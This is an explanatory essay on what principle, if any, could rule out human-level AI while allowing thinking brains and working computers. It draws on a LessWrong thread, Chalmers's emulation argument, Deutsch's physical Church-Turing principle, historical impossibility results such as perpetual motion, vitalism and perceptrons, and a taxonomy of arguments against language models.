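# What principle could make strong AI impossible while brains and computers exist?

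## The question and the terms

Strong AI most commonly means a machine with the general intellectual ability of a human being. The argument over whether anyone could build one is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, considered a long list of objections in 1950. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter from an older edition of their AI textbook, that his list includes virtually every objection critics raised over the following half-century. Most of the objections concern something machines supposedly lack, such as feeling, originality or mathematical insight. People less often ask what any principle that ruled out strong AI would have to be like.

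The question comes from a thread on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI, titled *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* Its author, apparently a user called listic, was thinking of writing a science-fiction story and wanted the best reasons why strong AI might turn out to be impossible. Commenters suggested secret overlords, civilisations that collapse too early, and a simulated universe whose software sabotages every attempt. One commenter argued that when people discover that something is impossible, they have generally discovered a principle that prevents it, and asked what principle could prohibit strong AI but still permit brains and computers, which plainly exist.

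A principle that makes strong AI impossible must still allow for thinking brains and working computers, which is harder than it looks. If matter could not think, strong AI would be impossible, but brains could not think either. A principle that no machine can carry out a chain of logical steps would rule out pocket calculators along with strong AI.

The answer was that human-level AI requires advanced tools, and that making them requires an understanding the "hardware" of the human brain may be unable to reach. Computers don't have that limitation, but people would need the same understanding to program them to serve as the tools. Whether or not the argument works, it has the right form, because it includes both an obstacle and a reason why the obstacle stops us.

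Many people who think strong AI is impossible have no particular obstacle in mind. Another user, Lalartu, remarked that the idea that no computer could simulate a brain is widely accepted without much evidence. Someone replied that they had never come across the idea. A third user offered odds of better than four to one that the first person in a business suit in a coffee shop outside the San Francisco Bay Area would call it impossible to simulate brains on computers. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it is probably a good bet, but that person gives us no reason to agree unless they can say what stands in the way. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, expects the same of experts. He writes on his blog that his field has a standard for showing that something is impossible, and that an argument by the AI researcher François Chollet comes nowhere near it. He finds the near-certainty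 of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, on the other side, just as unwarranted. In this report, "the barrier" means the obstacle that a sceptic should name, whether it is a law of nature, a theorem, a cost or a human limit.

### Ability and minds

People switch between two meanings of "strong AI". In the sense above, it means a machine that can do the intellectual work people can do. The philosopher John Searle used the term for a program that really has a mind, rather than one that only behaves as though it does. Russell and Norvig follow the philosophers, defining the weak AI hypothesis as the claim that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the strong AI hypothesis as the claim that machines that act this way are actually thinking. Engineers therefore use "strong AI" for roughly what philosophers would call a thorough form of weak AI.

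Searle argued that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of mental processes to have mental processes. Russell and Norvig reply that a simulation of addition is addition, and a simulated chess game is a chess game. Whether thinking is more like a storm or more like addition depends on one's theory of mental states.

In brain emulation, scientists would scan a brain and run a computer model of it detailed enough to behave as the brain does. A writer in The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, calls it an open question whether a computer running such a program would be a mind, or be conscious. If some law of nature reserves consciousness for living neurons, an emulation of a mathematician's brain has no inner life, and strong AI in Searle's sense fails. But the emulation still proves theorems and referees papers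 just as the mathematician would, so the law does not prevent strong AI in the sense of ability.

For many purposes, the ability is what matters. The companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues in *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* that the danger depends on whether machines become able to predict and steer the world, whatever one thinks about their consciousness. It makes sense to reserve the plain term "strong AI" for ability, and to say "Searle's sense" when the question is whether a program has a mind.

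"Human-level" also needs defining. Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, points out that an AI's skills may develop at different rates, so by the time it has every human skill it will be far better than people at many of them. Any human-level AI built today would be much better than a person at arithmetic. Human level is therefore a minimum. Grace's title also specifies human cost, since a machine that can do a clerk's work but costs as much as a power station is a different achievement from one that costs as much as the clerk.

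"General" here means about as versatile as humans, not universal. One of the LessWrong commenters suggested that there may be no such thing as general intelligence, even in humans, just a bundle of hacks that work well enough in a given context. Another answered that the machine only needs to match human versatility. If human intelligence is a bundle of hacks, a machine with an equally good bundle would qualify.

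### What computers can compute, and at what price

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares and a head that reads one square at a time. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table of rules specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. With the right table, the machine can compute anything that a laptop or a supercomputer can, though far more slowly. Its tape never runs out, whereas real computers are finite, as Russell and Norvig note, so strictly speaking they can do less.

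A problem is computable if some table of rules would let such a machine reach the right answer in every case, given unlimited time and tape. Multiplication is computable. Perfect chess is too, because the machine could work through every possible line of play. Some problems are not computable. Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

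The word "unlimited" matters in that definition. One commenter argued that even if human thought is computable, it does not follow that anyone could build its equivalent on a different kind of hardware under practical constraints. The commenter compared this to running Google on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century. A large enough Engine could do it in theory, but it would take a very long time to return search results.

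*Philosophical Foundations* describes a problem that is easy in theory. A computer with k bits of storage, a bit being a single 0 or 1, can hold 2^k different programs, and one could find the best program by listing them all and testing each one. With 10 bits, there are 1,024 programs to test. With 300 bits, about enough to store forty typed characters, there are roughly 2 × 10^90, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Each extra bit doubles the number of programs to test. A problem is intractable when it is computable but the resources it needs grow out of reach in this way as the problem gets larger.

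A problem can be tractable even when it has a huge number of possibilities. The thread gives the example of testing whether an n-digit number is prime. The number of possible divisors grows exponentially with n, but there is a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n, without trying the divisors one by one. For other problems, nobody has found a way to avoid the search. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. A commenter compares solving one to looking in a haystack for a needle you would recognize. An NP-hard problem, such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it.

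Results of this sort describe how the computing resources a task needs grow with its size, usually in the worst case. A brain has a particular size, and a proof that a task becomes infeasible as it grows does not establish how hard the task is at that size.

Whether a rule can be learned is a separate question from whether it can be computed. A rule is learnable if a feasible amount of data and computation is enough to work it out from examples, at least well enough to handle new cases. With a modern cipher, anyone who has the key can encrypt a message in a tiny fraction of a second. Someone without the key has no known practical way to work out how to encrypt the next message, even after seeing a million messages together with their encrypted versions. A mind's program could conceivably be like this, able to run comfortably on existing machines but impossible to find through any amount of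 training.

### How impossible is impossible?

Lalartu asked whether the thread was about something "impossible in principle" or something that "will never be built by our civilization". The author replied that either would be fine. A further comment, apparently from the same person, says that the real interest was in why human civilisation might be unable to build strong AI "in a century or ten". A novelist can afford to be relaxed about this. Anyone weighing the claim cannot, because "impossible" comes in at least five strengths:

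- Contradictory. The description cancels itself out, as with a largest whole number, and no change in physics or technology would help.
- Against physical law. The description makes sense, but nature does not allow the thing. Perpetual-motion machines are the usual example.
- Intractable. Physics has no objection to any single step, but there are too many steps, as in the search through every 300-bit program.
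- Beyond human builders. The thing can exist and would run at a bearable cost, but people cannot work out how to make it. One commenter held that our existence proves only that intelligence is "evolvable", which leaves open whether it is "makeable".
- Not achieved within some period. Lalartu's version is that technical progress slows to a halt before anyone reaches the necessary capability.

If strong AI is contradictory, it will never be built, but a failure to build it would not show that it is contradictory. A thousand years of failed attempts would be decent evidence that humans cannot build strong AI, but very poor evidence that it breaks a law of physics. Failure within a given period may have nothing to do with machines or minds, since a long war or a shortage of money could cause it.

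### Routes, and what to ask of a barrier

A barrier may also block one way of building a mind but not another. Engineers could design strong AI by working out how thought works and writing it down. They could copy a brain, which might take less understanding. One commenter argued that with enough data about a physical system, enough time and enough engineering skill, people should be able to duplicate it without knowing how it works. The New Atlantis writer warns that even a completely accurate model of the brain would not necessarily bring an understanding of the mind. Engineers could also train a system on data, as developers do with modern AI. The If Anyone Builds It website describes the resulting systems as grown rather than crafted, though they are not alive. They could set up a blind search like evolution, which produced human intelligence but took a few billion years. Or they could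 grow a mind from living tissue.

Living tissue makes it harder to say what counts as artificial. One commenter claimed that a person conceived by artificial insemination is technically a strong AI. Another would reserve the term for a thinking machine whose design differs significantly from any natural one. The stricter usage seems right, if only because strong AI would already exist under the looser one, which makes the question trivial. Cultured neurons in an arrangement no animal has had are a fair borderline case.

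Any proposed barrier raises four questions: what it is, how brains get past it, why computers or the people who build them fail to, and which routes to strong AI it leaves open.

A commenter in the same thread suggested that biological cells may just happen to suit the kind of computation that intelligence requires, so that computers of the usual design would need many times as much power for the same results. Brains avoid this barrier because they consist of the right cells. For computers, adding servers might not help, because of limits on scaling and bandwidth. But the commenter saw that strong AI might still be built from cultivated cells, so the suggestion could establish at most that strong AI will not run on conventional hardware. The commenter also did not think the suggestion was likely to be true, since brain implants already mimic the functions of small parts of the brain, although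 not the parts that do the most interesting work.

Several people in the thread proposed that reasoning depends on souls. This would be a barrier to strong AI, and it would account for brains if souls attach to them, but it doesn't explain why souls wouldn't attach to computers too. As one user pointed out, researchers would then have to find out which properties of a material attract souls, and build computers from materials that have them.

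## How impossibility has been established in other fields

History offers many cases for checking the claim, made in the thread *What if Strong AI is just not possible?*, that an impossibility generally comes with a principle. Perpetual motion and solving the halting problem in general are still considered impossible. But in nineteenth-century chemistry and early neural network research, people declared things out of reach that were later achieved. In the neural network case, they had started from a valid theorem.

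### Perpetual motion

A perpetual-motion machine would do useful work forever without any outside supply of energy. Around 1150 the Indian mathematician Bhāskara II described a wheel with tilted spokes partly full of mercury, whose flow would supposedly keep one side of the wheel heavier. It would not have worked, and neither did the designs that inventors produced over the following centuries. These failures don't prove that every future design will fail. *Perpetual Movement*, an entry apparently from the first edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, states only that there is "reason to think", from the principles of mechanics, that perpetual motion is impossible.

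Physicists assumed that perpetual motion was impossible long before anyone could justify the belief. Ernst Mach, in *On the Principle of the Conservation of Energy*, collects examples, beginning with the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin in 1605. Stevin imagined a loop of fourteen equal balls draped over a triangular block, with four balls on the long slope, two on the short slope and the other eight hanging below. If the four pulled harder than the two, the loop would start to slide. But each ball would move into the place of the one ahead, leaving the arrangement unchanged, so the loop would slide forever. Stevin considered this absurd and concluded that the four and the two must balance, which gave him the law for weights on slopes. Mach concludes that the belief is older than the science of mechanics, which was built partly on it.

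Mechanics covers only mechanical machines, though. In *On the Conservation of Force*, a popular lecture from the winter of 1862–63, the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz explained that eighteenth-century mathematicians could rule out perpetual motion by the mechanical forces they knew, but not by a machine that also used heat, chemical reactions, electricity and magnetism. An inventor could still hope to turn work into heat, then turn the heat back into more work than he started with. The historians Bowler and Morus (2020) point out that Helmholtz saw this hope as one of the things that led to the law of conservation of energy.

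Closing the loophole required measurement. James Joule, an English brewer, churned water with paddles and recorded how much it warmed up. In the results that Helmholtz quotes, warming water by one degree Celsius takes as much work as lifting it about 425 metres. Figures from the compression and expansion of gases, where heat can also turn back into work, are 426.0 metres for air, 425.3 for hydrogen and a slightly higher 431.3 for nitrogen. If the rate of exchange had depended on the direction, a machine could have gained energy by converting work to heat and back. The law of conservation of energy (Helmholtz called it "force") generalises the result by stating that energy changes form but the total stays the same. A machine that puts out more work than it takes in would violate this law whatever its parts, so it can be ruled out without finding the flaw in its design.

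Conservation of energy does not rule out every machine that runs without fuel. A ship that ran on the enormous amount of heat in the sea would not create any energy. In 1851 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, excluded such a ship with an axiom that the blog post *On Mechanics XVI* (2025) reprints. It states that no inanimate agency can get work out of matter by cooling it below the temperature of the coldest thing around it. Thomson added in a footnote that otherwise a machine could run by cooling the sea, with no limit until the whole world had lost its heat. His axiom is a version of the second law of thermodynamics.

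Kelvin did not derive the axiom from anything deeper, but it applies to every design, and people can check its consequences. In an example Mach gives, Kelvin's brother James, reasoning from an earlier principle of the same kind, imagined an engine that runs on water freezing under pressure. Unless pressure lowered the freezing point, the engine would produce work from nothing. He calculated that each extra atmosphere must lower it by 0.0075°C, and experiments confirmed this. So there is a principle behind the impossibility of perpetual motion, as the commenter would expect, but physicists believed in the impossibility first and based the principle on it.

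### The halting problem

Turing's result needs no experiments. He framed it in terms of machines that print digits forever, and the usual modern version of the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has written a program, H, that takes the text of any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether that program will eventually stop on that input.
2. Use H to write another program, D. D takes the text of a program and gets H's answer on whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. If the answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops.
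3. Run D on its own text. If H reports that D stops, D runs forever. If H reports that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so there can be no such program.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text, the diagonal squares show what each program does when given its own text, and D does the opposite in each case.

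The theorem rules out a single program that can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Particular cases are often easy. A program that only prints "hello" will stop, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number without limit will not. A checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" need never make a mistake, and programmers find such checkers useful. The theorem also depends on unlimited memory. A closed computer with k bits of memory has only 2^k possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. In theory, another program could settle every such case by counting steps, though the count would be impractically long.

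As far as anyone knows, people can't do what H would have to do either. For example, a short program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Anyone who wants to use Turing's theorem against strong AI has to show that its limit doesn't apply to human thinkers. Arguments from Gödel's theorem, a related result about mathematical proof, try to show this.

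### The vital force

Early nineteenth-century chemists had something much closer to a selective principle. Living things make urea, sugar and fat. Chemists could break such compounds down but could rarely build them from mineral ingredients, and many concluded that building them required a vital force found only in living bodies. Under this doctrine, called vitalism, the barrier was the lack of a vital force, which organisms had and chemists' flasks didn't. That explained why organisms could make the compounds when chemists couldn't, and a barrier to strong AI needs the same kind of explanation for brains and computers.

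In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler tried to make a salt called ammonium cyanate and instead got urea, which animals excrete in urine. He wrote to the Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius that he could make urea without needing a kidney. Textbooks often present this as the end of vitalism, but historians of chemistry have been correcting the story since at least 1944, when Douglas McKie called it a legend. Wöhler's cyanate came from animal material, so a vitalist could reply that it already contained the vital force. Or the vitalist could concede that urea, a mere waste product, didn't require a vital force but maintain that everything else living things make does.

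In 1845 Hermann Kolbe completed a synthesis of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, starting from carbon disulphide, which chemists could make from carbon and sulphur. In the 1850s Marcellin Berthelot made many more organic compounds, including alcohol. No single experiment settled whether organic compounds needed a vital force, but the list of those that supposedly did kept getting shorter.

Physics also had a selective principle, which was stricter for engines than for living things. Kelvin, one of the founders of thermodynamics, limited his axiom of 1851 to "inanimate material agency". The next year, in *On a Universal Tendency in Nature*, he wrote that inanimate processes cannot restore mechanical energy without dissipating at least as much, and that living matter "probably never" does so either. This left a small possibility of exceptions for plants, animals and the human will. Kelvin had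 no example of one, and the second law as physicists now use it does not exempt living things.

As a student, Helmholtz was taught that a vital force directs the chemistry of the body, which seemed to him a kind of biological perpetual motion. He later said that this reaction first inspired *On the Conservation of Force*, the memoir he read to the Physical Society of Berlin in July 1847.

The chemists' claim that organic compounds required a vital force was weak because nobody could measure the force or calculate which compounds needed it. In practice, chemists assumed a compound needed it if they had not yet made it.

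### Perceptrons

A perceptron is an early kind of artificial neural network. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. It learns by adjusting the weights. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such devices cannot do.

The best-known example is XOR, or "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The perceptron has to meet these conditions:

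- With both inputs at 0, the sum is 0 and the output should be 0, so t is at least 0.
- With only the first input at 1, the output should be 1, so w₁ is greater than t.
- With only the second input at 1, w₂ is greater than t for the same reason.
- With both inputs at 1, the output should be 0, so w₁ + w₂ is no greater than t.

A single perceptron cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The perceptron outputs 1 only when the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than a threshold t. XOR is 0 when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It is 1 when only one input is 1, so each weight must be greater than t. The two weights therefore add up to more than 2t, which is at least t. But XOR is 0 when both inputs are 1, so the same sum must not be greater than t. No weights meet all these conditions, so training cannot find any. On a graph of the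 two inputs, a perceptron can only separate the 1s from the 0s with a straight line, and no line can do this for XOR because its 1s are at opposite corners of a square and its 0s are at the other two.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are on, and an output unit subtracts the second result from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do such things. They judged that work on many-layered versions would probably be sterile, but they offered this as an intuition and had no theorem for it.

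In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Michael Guerzhoy (2026) distinguishes two readings of Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969). On the narrow reading, single-layer perceptrons cannot represent certain functions, which is proven. On the broad reading, networks with several layers could not handle more complex functions at any practical size. This is a claim about the resources required, and the single-layer proof does not support it. Many people took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, and the field was out of favour for much of the 1970s, although historians disagree about how much the book contributed. In the 1980s researchers popularised a practical way to train networks with several layers, and today's language models are neural networks with many layers.

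### How the claims go wrong

The 1969 XOR theorem is still true, but people wrongly applied it to networks that did not meet its assumptions. Physicists are familiar with this problem because they often prove "no-go theorems", which rule out whole classes of theories. Hossenfelder (2010) writes in *At the Frontier of Knowledge* that physicists have a love-hate relationship with these theorems, because they like narrowing down the options but dislike having their own ruled out.

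How much a no-go theorem rules out depends on its assumptions. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) uses the example of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. Social choice theorists responded by asking which conditions they could relax, and their field grew as a result. The paper recommends treating a theorem's assumptions as adjustable.

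Impossibility proofs sometimes rest on assumptions that are less safe than they look. In quantum mechanics, several theorems had supposedly shown that no deeper theory with "hidden variables" could complete the existing one. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) recalls that John Bell, in the paper that proved his own theorem, began by explaining why the earlier ones were far from showing this. Even a sound theorem about nature may tell engineers little about what they can build. Bell's theorem limits how far a locally causal account, in which distant things do not influence each other directly, can explain certain quantum measurements. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that some results of this sort do not rule out the classical systems that people can actually build to reproduce quantum statistics.

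Vitalism's supporters made a different mistake. They had no theorem to misapply, but they mistook the limits of the chemistry of their day for a law of nature. Arguments against strong AI often make a similar mistake. *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, a LessWrong post, criticizes papers that rest on the unsupported claim that only humans can do something, such as exercise free will or creativity. It is equally critical of optimists who argue from the growth of computing power alone, an argument that treats past success as a law.

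Some arguments cannot be tested. One of the post's commenters describes the view that anything a machine does is just computation, not thinking. This view concerns strong AI in Searle's sense, so nothing a machine achieves can count against it.

### Arguments about language models

Guerzhoy classifies modern sceptical arguments about autoregressive language models by the kind of impossibility each argument requires. These models, the kind behind today's chatbots, produce text one piece at a time, based on the text so far. He asks what an argument would have to mean, in terms of the theory of computation, to show that such a model cannot produce language at a human level.

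| Type of claim | What it means for human-level language | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No Turing machine can produce it | Gödel's theorem limits what a program can reason about |
| Intractable | A Turing machine could produce it, but at an impossible cost | Thinking requires working out which facts an action leaves unchanged, which is intractable in general |
| Unlearnable | A machine could run the right program, but the model cannot acquire it from a feasible amount of data | Text alone does not teach a model how the world works |
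| Not representable | No setting of the model's weights would do the job | Models only stitch together word sequences they have seen |
| Category error | Producing language is not a computational process at all | Training on the form of words cannot lead to their meaning |

Guerzhoy also distinguishes claims that something *is* uncomputable or intractable, which need proof, from claims that it *may be*, which are conjectures.

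He finds that a surprisingly large number of the arguments are about learnability, even when they sound stronger. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, argues that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things work that lets a system predict what will happen. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions, so a suitable network could presumably hold a world model. That leaves the question of whether training on text would ever produce one, even though LeCun's argument sounds like a claim about what the networks can contain.

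In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that completing the prompt "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3, its larger successor, came out the same year and could do such sums. Guerzhoy suggests that their intuition came from GPT-2's mistakes, which looked like those of a system producing digits more or less arbitrarily. That was a reasonable description of GPT-2, but Bender and Koller treated one system's failure as a law about every possible language model, much as the vitalists had done with their own failures.

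The finding about learnability deserves some caution because the lead is small. On a rough count, five of the fourteen or so arguments that Guerzhoy classifies fall mainly under learnability and four under representation. The finding also depends partly on a rule he adopts at the start. By default, he treats a claim that language models lack some mechanism as a claim about learning, for the reason that applies to LeCun's argument. The rule is sensible, but it would misclassify the argument of a critic who meant that the architecture could not hold the mechanism.

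The sample also covers only prominent arguments about one type of system. It leaves out barriers that could matter more for strong AI in general, such as the price of hardware, the limits of human engineers, or a need for some special material. A proof that human-level language is uncomputable would apply to every computer, whereas a proof that language models cannot learn it would rule out only one version of the training route. Engineers could still design a mind, copy a brain, or train a system with a different inductive bias (built-in preferences about how to generalise). One of the learnability arguments relies on brains having a better bias. As Guerzhoy reads a 2023 newspaper essay by the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors, children learn a language from very little data because of innate structure that the models lack. That structure would explain how brains get past the barrier,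 but builders might try to add it to a machine.

Guerzhoy finds that even the sceptical arguments he can state precisely are far from proof, though he does not claim to have refuted the sceptics. The arguments usually fall short because too little is known about human thought, or because the relevant theorems concern the hardest cases of a problem rather than the typical ones. He argues that the Ingenia theorem, a 2024 result with a formal proof, establishes something different from its headline claim. He also expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, it will happen before anyone proves that it is possible.

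### Barriers that nobody can state yet

A real barrier can exist long before anyone can state it. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, recounts how the Paris Academy of Sciences dealt with one in the eighteenth century. Amateurs kept sending in solutions to the ancient problem of squaring the circle, which is to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. In 1701 the Academy's memoirs remarked that geometers would long since have agreed this was impossible if they were willing to accept strong likelihood without proof. By 1775 the Academy had received more than three hundred papers on the problem. A paper from a valet to the Duke of Orléans finally prompted it to vote to stop examining them. The valet had put pi at 256/81 using a rule that the square root of a number is one eighth of it, which holds for 64 but not for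 numbers in general. The Academy also stopped accepting papers on trisecting an angle and on perpetual motion.

Nobody had yet proved any of the three impossible. Johann Heinrich Lambert had recently shown that pi cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers, but this was only a step towards proving that the circle cannot be squared. Pierre Wantzel proved the trisection of the angle impossible in 1837, the law of conservation of energy ruled out perpetual motion in the 1840s, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that the circle cannot be squared. The Academy was right about all three at least sixty years before they were settled. Its reasons included seventy years of experience, which it cited mostly as evidence that arguing with people who claimed to have squared the circle was a waste of time.

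A record of failure can be good evidence of impossibility, even though it misled the vitalists. The difference seems to be whether the tools change. People trying to square the circle had an exactly defined goal and the same ruler and compass as the ancient Greeks, so two thousand years of failure by the best mathematicians was strong evidence. Chemists kept discovering new reactions, and failures with the old ones were weak evidence about what the new ones would do. Strong AI is more like the chemists' problem, since the hardware and methods change from year to year.

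There could still be a barrier that nobody has noticed. One person in the *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* thread imagined that very complex systems might hit some limit on the integrity of their computations. In people, the resulting breakdowns might happen only once in a thousand years of thinking, and doctors might mistake them for mental illness. The comment includes no evidence, and there is no particular reason to believe it. But if such a limit existed, engineers would probably first meet it as a series of projects that failed for no obvious reason, and they would be unable to name the principle responsible. Hossenfelder argues that nobody can ever finally settle what is possible in physics. It is fair to ask people who claim to know that strong AI is impossible to name a principle, but the lack of a known barrier doesn't prove wrong someone who only suspects it.

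## What the existence of brains proves

One commenter in *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* argued that strong AI must be possible because we exist. Exactly replicating all the features of a human would produce a human, unless some form of dualism is true and people also need a soul. Another commenter called brains an existence proof, meaning an actual case that shows something is possible. If the argument works, no principle rules out strong AI while allowing brains, so nobody needs to examine the proposed barriers one at a time.

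### The emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers has a more careful version. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, starts from three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI before long, "absent defeaters". He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is strong AI defined by ability, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI.

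Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every organ of the body, including the heart, appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. The premise that the brain is a machine is not about computers.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the premise about emulation. The first is that if a computer can simulate physics at the smallest scale to any degree of accuracy, it can simulate any system governed by that physics, including a brain. The second is that researchers keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and he sees no sign of a limit. The first argument concerns what a computer could do in principle, so the forecast that people will emulate a brain within centuries rests on the second alone.

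The last premise is true almost by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and counts something as an emulation only if it reproduces a brain's approximate patterns of behaviour. This sets aside the objections of John Searle and Ned Block, who argue that an emulation might behave correctly but have no mind.

Other critics deny that a computer could emulate a brain. The mathematician Roger Penrose, for example, thinks that brains rely on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers believes Penrose is wrong, and adds that AI doesn't have to be a computer program. If brains use such quantum processes, engineers could build artificial devices that use them too.

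This reply preserves the conclusion but weakens the argument for it. If Penrose is right, there is a limit to how closely computers can simulate the brain's physics, so Chalmers loses his main support for the emulation premise. He would need to show instead that people could harness a process nobody yet understands. The resulting machine would be artificial but not a digital computer.

### Deutsch's principle

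The physicist David Deutsch turned the claim that computers can simulate physical things into a principle of physics. In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church had each proposed, in different terms, that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. Deutsch wanted a claim about nature rather than human calculation, so in a 1985 paper on quantum computers he proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A universal computer is one that can do the work of any other computer, given the right program.

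A brain is a finite physical system, so Deutsch's principle covers it, however neurons turn out to work. This makes the principle the strongest general argument against a law that lets brains think but stops every computer from doing the same. Anyone who believes in such a law has to deny the principle or explain why it doesn't apply.

The principle could be false, since its truth depends on the laws of physics. Deutsch pointed out that it fails for Turing machines in classical physics, where quantities such as position vary continuously, because a machine with a limited set of symbols can't represent every position exactly. He argued that quantum theory is compatible with the principle if the universal computer is a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can approximate the same results to any desired accuracy, but the known general methods slow down exponentially as the quantum system grows.

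In 2009 a physicist argued in a comment on a New Atlantis blog post that if the brain obeys the laws of physics, a sufficiently powerful digital computer can simulate it. The post's author replied that this would be true under Newton's mechanics, but that the question remained open because quantum mechanics may be indeterministic.

Indeterminism alone is not much of an obstacle to strong AI. If chance determines whether a neuron fires, no computer can predict exactly what a particular brain will do next, but neither could an exact copy of the brain. A program with a source of random numbers can reproduce the probabilities, and its behaviour would then differ from the brain's no more than the copy's would.

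The author's worry about approximation is harder to dismiss. Small errors in a model of a neuron might disappear among the brain's own noise, or they might add up to very different behaviour. The post compares these errors to those of a processor that malfunctions at a low but regular rate. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, two thorough critics of strong AI, reject Deutsch's principle for complex systems such as brains.

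Even if the principle is true, it allows the computer unlimited time and memory, as the definition of "computable" does.

Deutsch later argued more broadly, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that people can achieve anything the laws of physics permit, given the right knowledge. Suppose the laws allowed some change in matter that nobody could ever bring about, however much they knew. That limit would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch would count it as a law of physics, so the laws would not allow the change after all.

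For strong AI, this means that if no law forbids the machine, some body of knowledge would be enough to build it. It doesn't follow that people can acquire that knowledge. Deutsch thinks they can, but he needs a separate argument about human understanding to show it. In a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, he argued that the laws of physics imply that artificial general intelligence is possible, but that nobody would build it without a breakthrough in philosophy.

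### Three different conclusions

People who argue from brains to strong AI may have any of three conclusions in mind:

- Some physical thing can think.
- A digital computer can think.
- People can build a digital computer that thinks.

The existence of brains shows only that some physical thing can think, in the sense of doing the intellectual work that people do, and even this assumes that brains think without help from a soul. The conclusion that a digital computer can think also requires Deutsch's principle, or at least the weaker premise that a computer can reproduce whatever features of the brain matter to thinking. On a real computer, the program must also fit in memory and finish in a reasonable time. The conclusion that people can build such a computer requires the further premise that they can find the right program and afford the machine.

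Flight is a useful comparison. In 1800, the existence of birds already proved that something heavier than air could fly. It did not prove that a steam engine could keep an aircraft up, which depended on how much power an engine could produce for its weight, or that anyone alive at the time could build an aircraft.

In the thread, someone answered the claim about replicating a human with "No, you would have created a human." A third user found this a pointless argument about words. It partly is, since an exact copy of a natural design isn't artificial in the stricter sense.

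The original commenter responded to the objection by changing the claim from an exact replica of a human to a functional equivalent. If brains are purely physical, an exact replica would think, because it would have everything the original has. A functional equivalent made of silicon would lack most of what the original has, so to conclude that it would think, we must also assume that thinking doesn't depend on any of the missing features.

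If engineers could assemble a copy of a brain atom by atom and it thought, then thinking would not depend on having parents or an evolutionary past. Some physicists suspect that a brain's quantum state cannot be copied, but a replica would only have to be close enough to think.

Another argument from Chalmers bears on the objection that intelligence may be "evolvable" but not "makeable". Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so he argues that people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He says one could resist this conclusion by arguing that evolution needed supernatural help, an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate.

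Apart from supernatural help, these are obstacles to building the machine, not to its working once built. A brain works because of how its parts are arranged now, regardless of how they got that way. The obstacles could still be a real barrier, but that would depend on how hard the search is and how capable people are, rather than on any difference between brains and computers.

### Souls

Dualism is the most direct way to rule out strong AI while accepting that brains think. The seventeenth-century French philosopher René Descartes held that the mind is a non-physical thing that acts on the body through the brain. If souls do the thinking, and they attach to brains but not to machines, then strong AI is impossible. This view denies Chalmers's premise that the brain is a machine.

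A soul could be a barrier to strong AI, in the sense of ability, only if it affected what people do as well as supplying conscious experience. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for the Cartesian kind, in which something non-physical also plays a substantial part in controlling behaviour. He does not consider the matter entirely settled, and he accepts that human-level AI may be impossible if such non-physical processes exist and nobody can emulate or create them.

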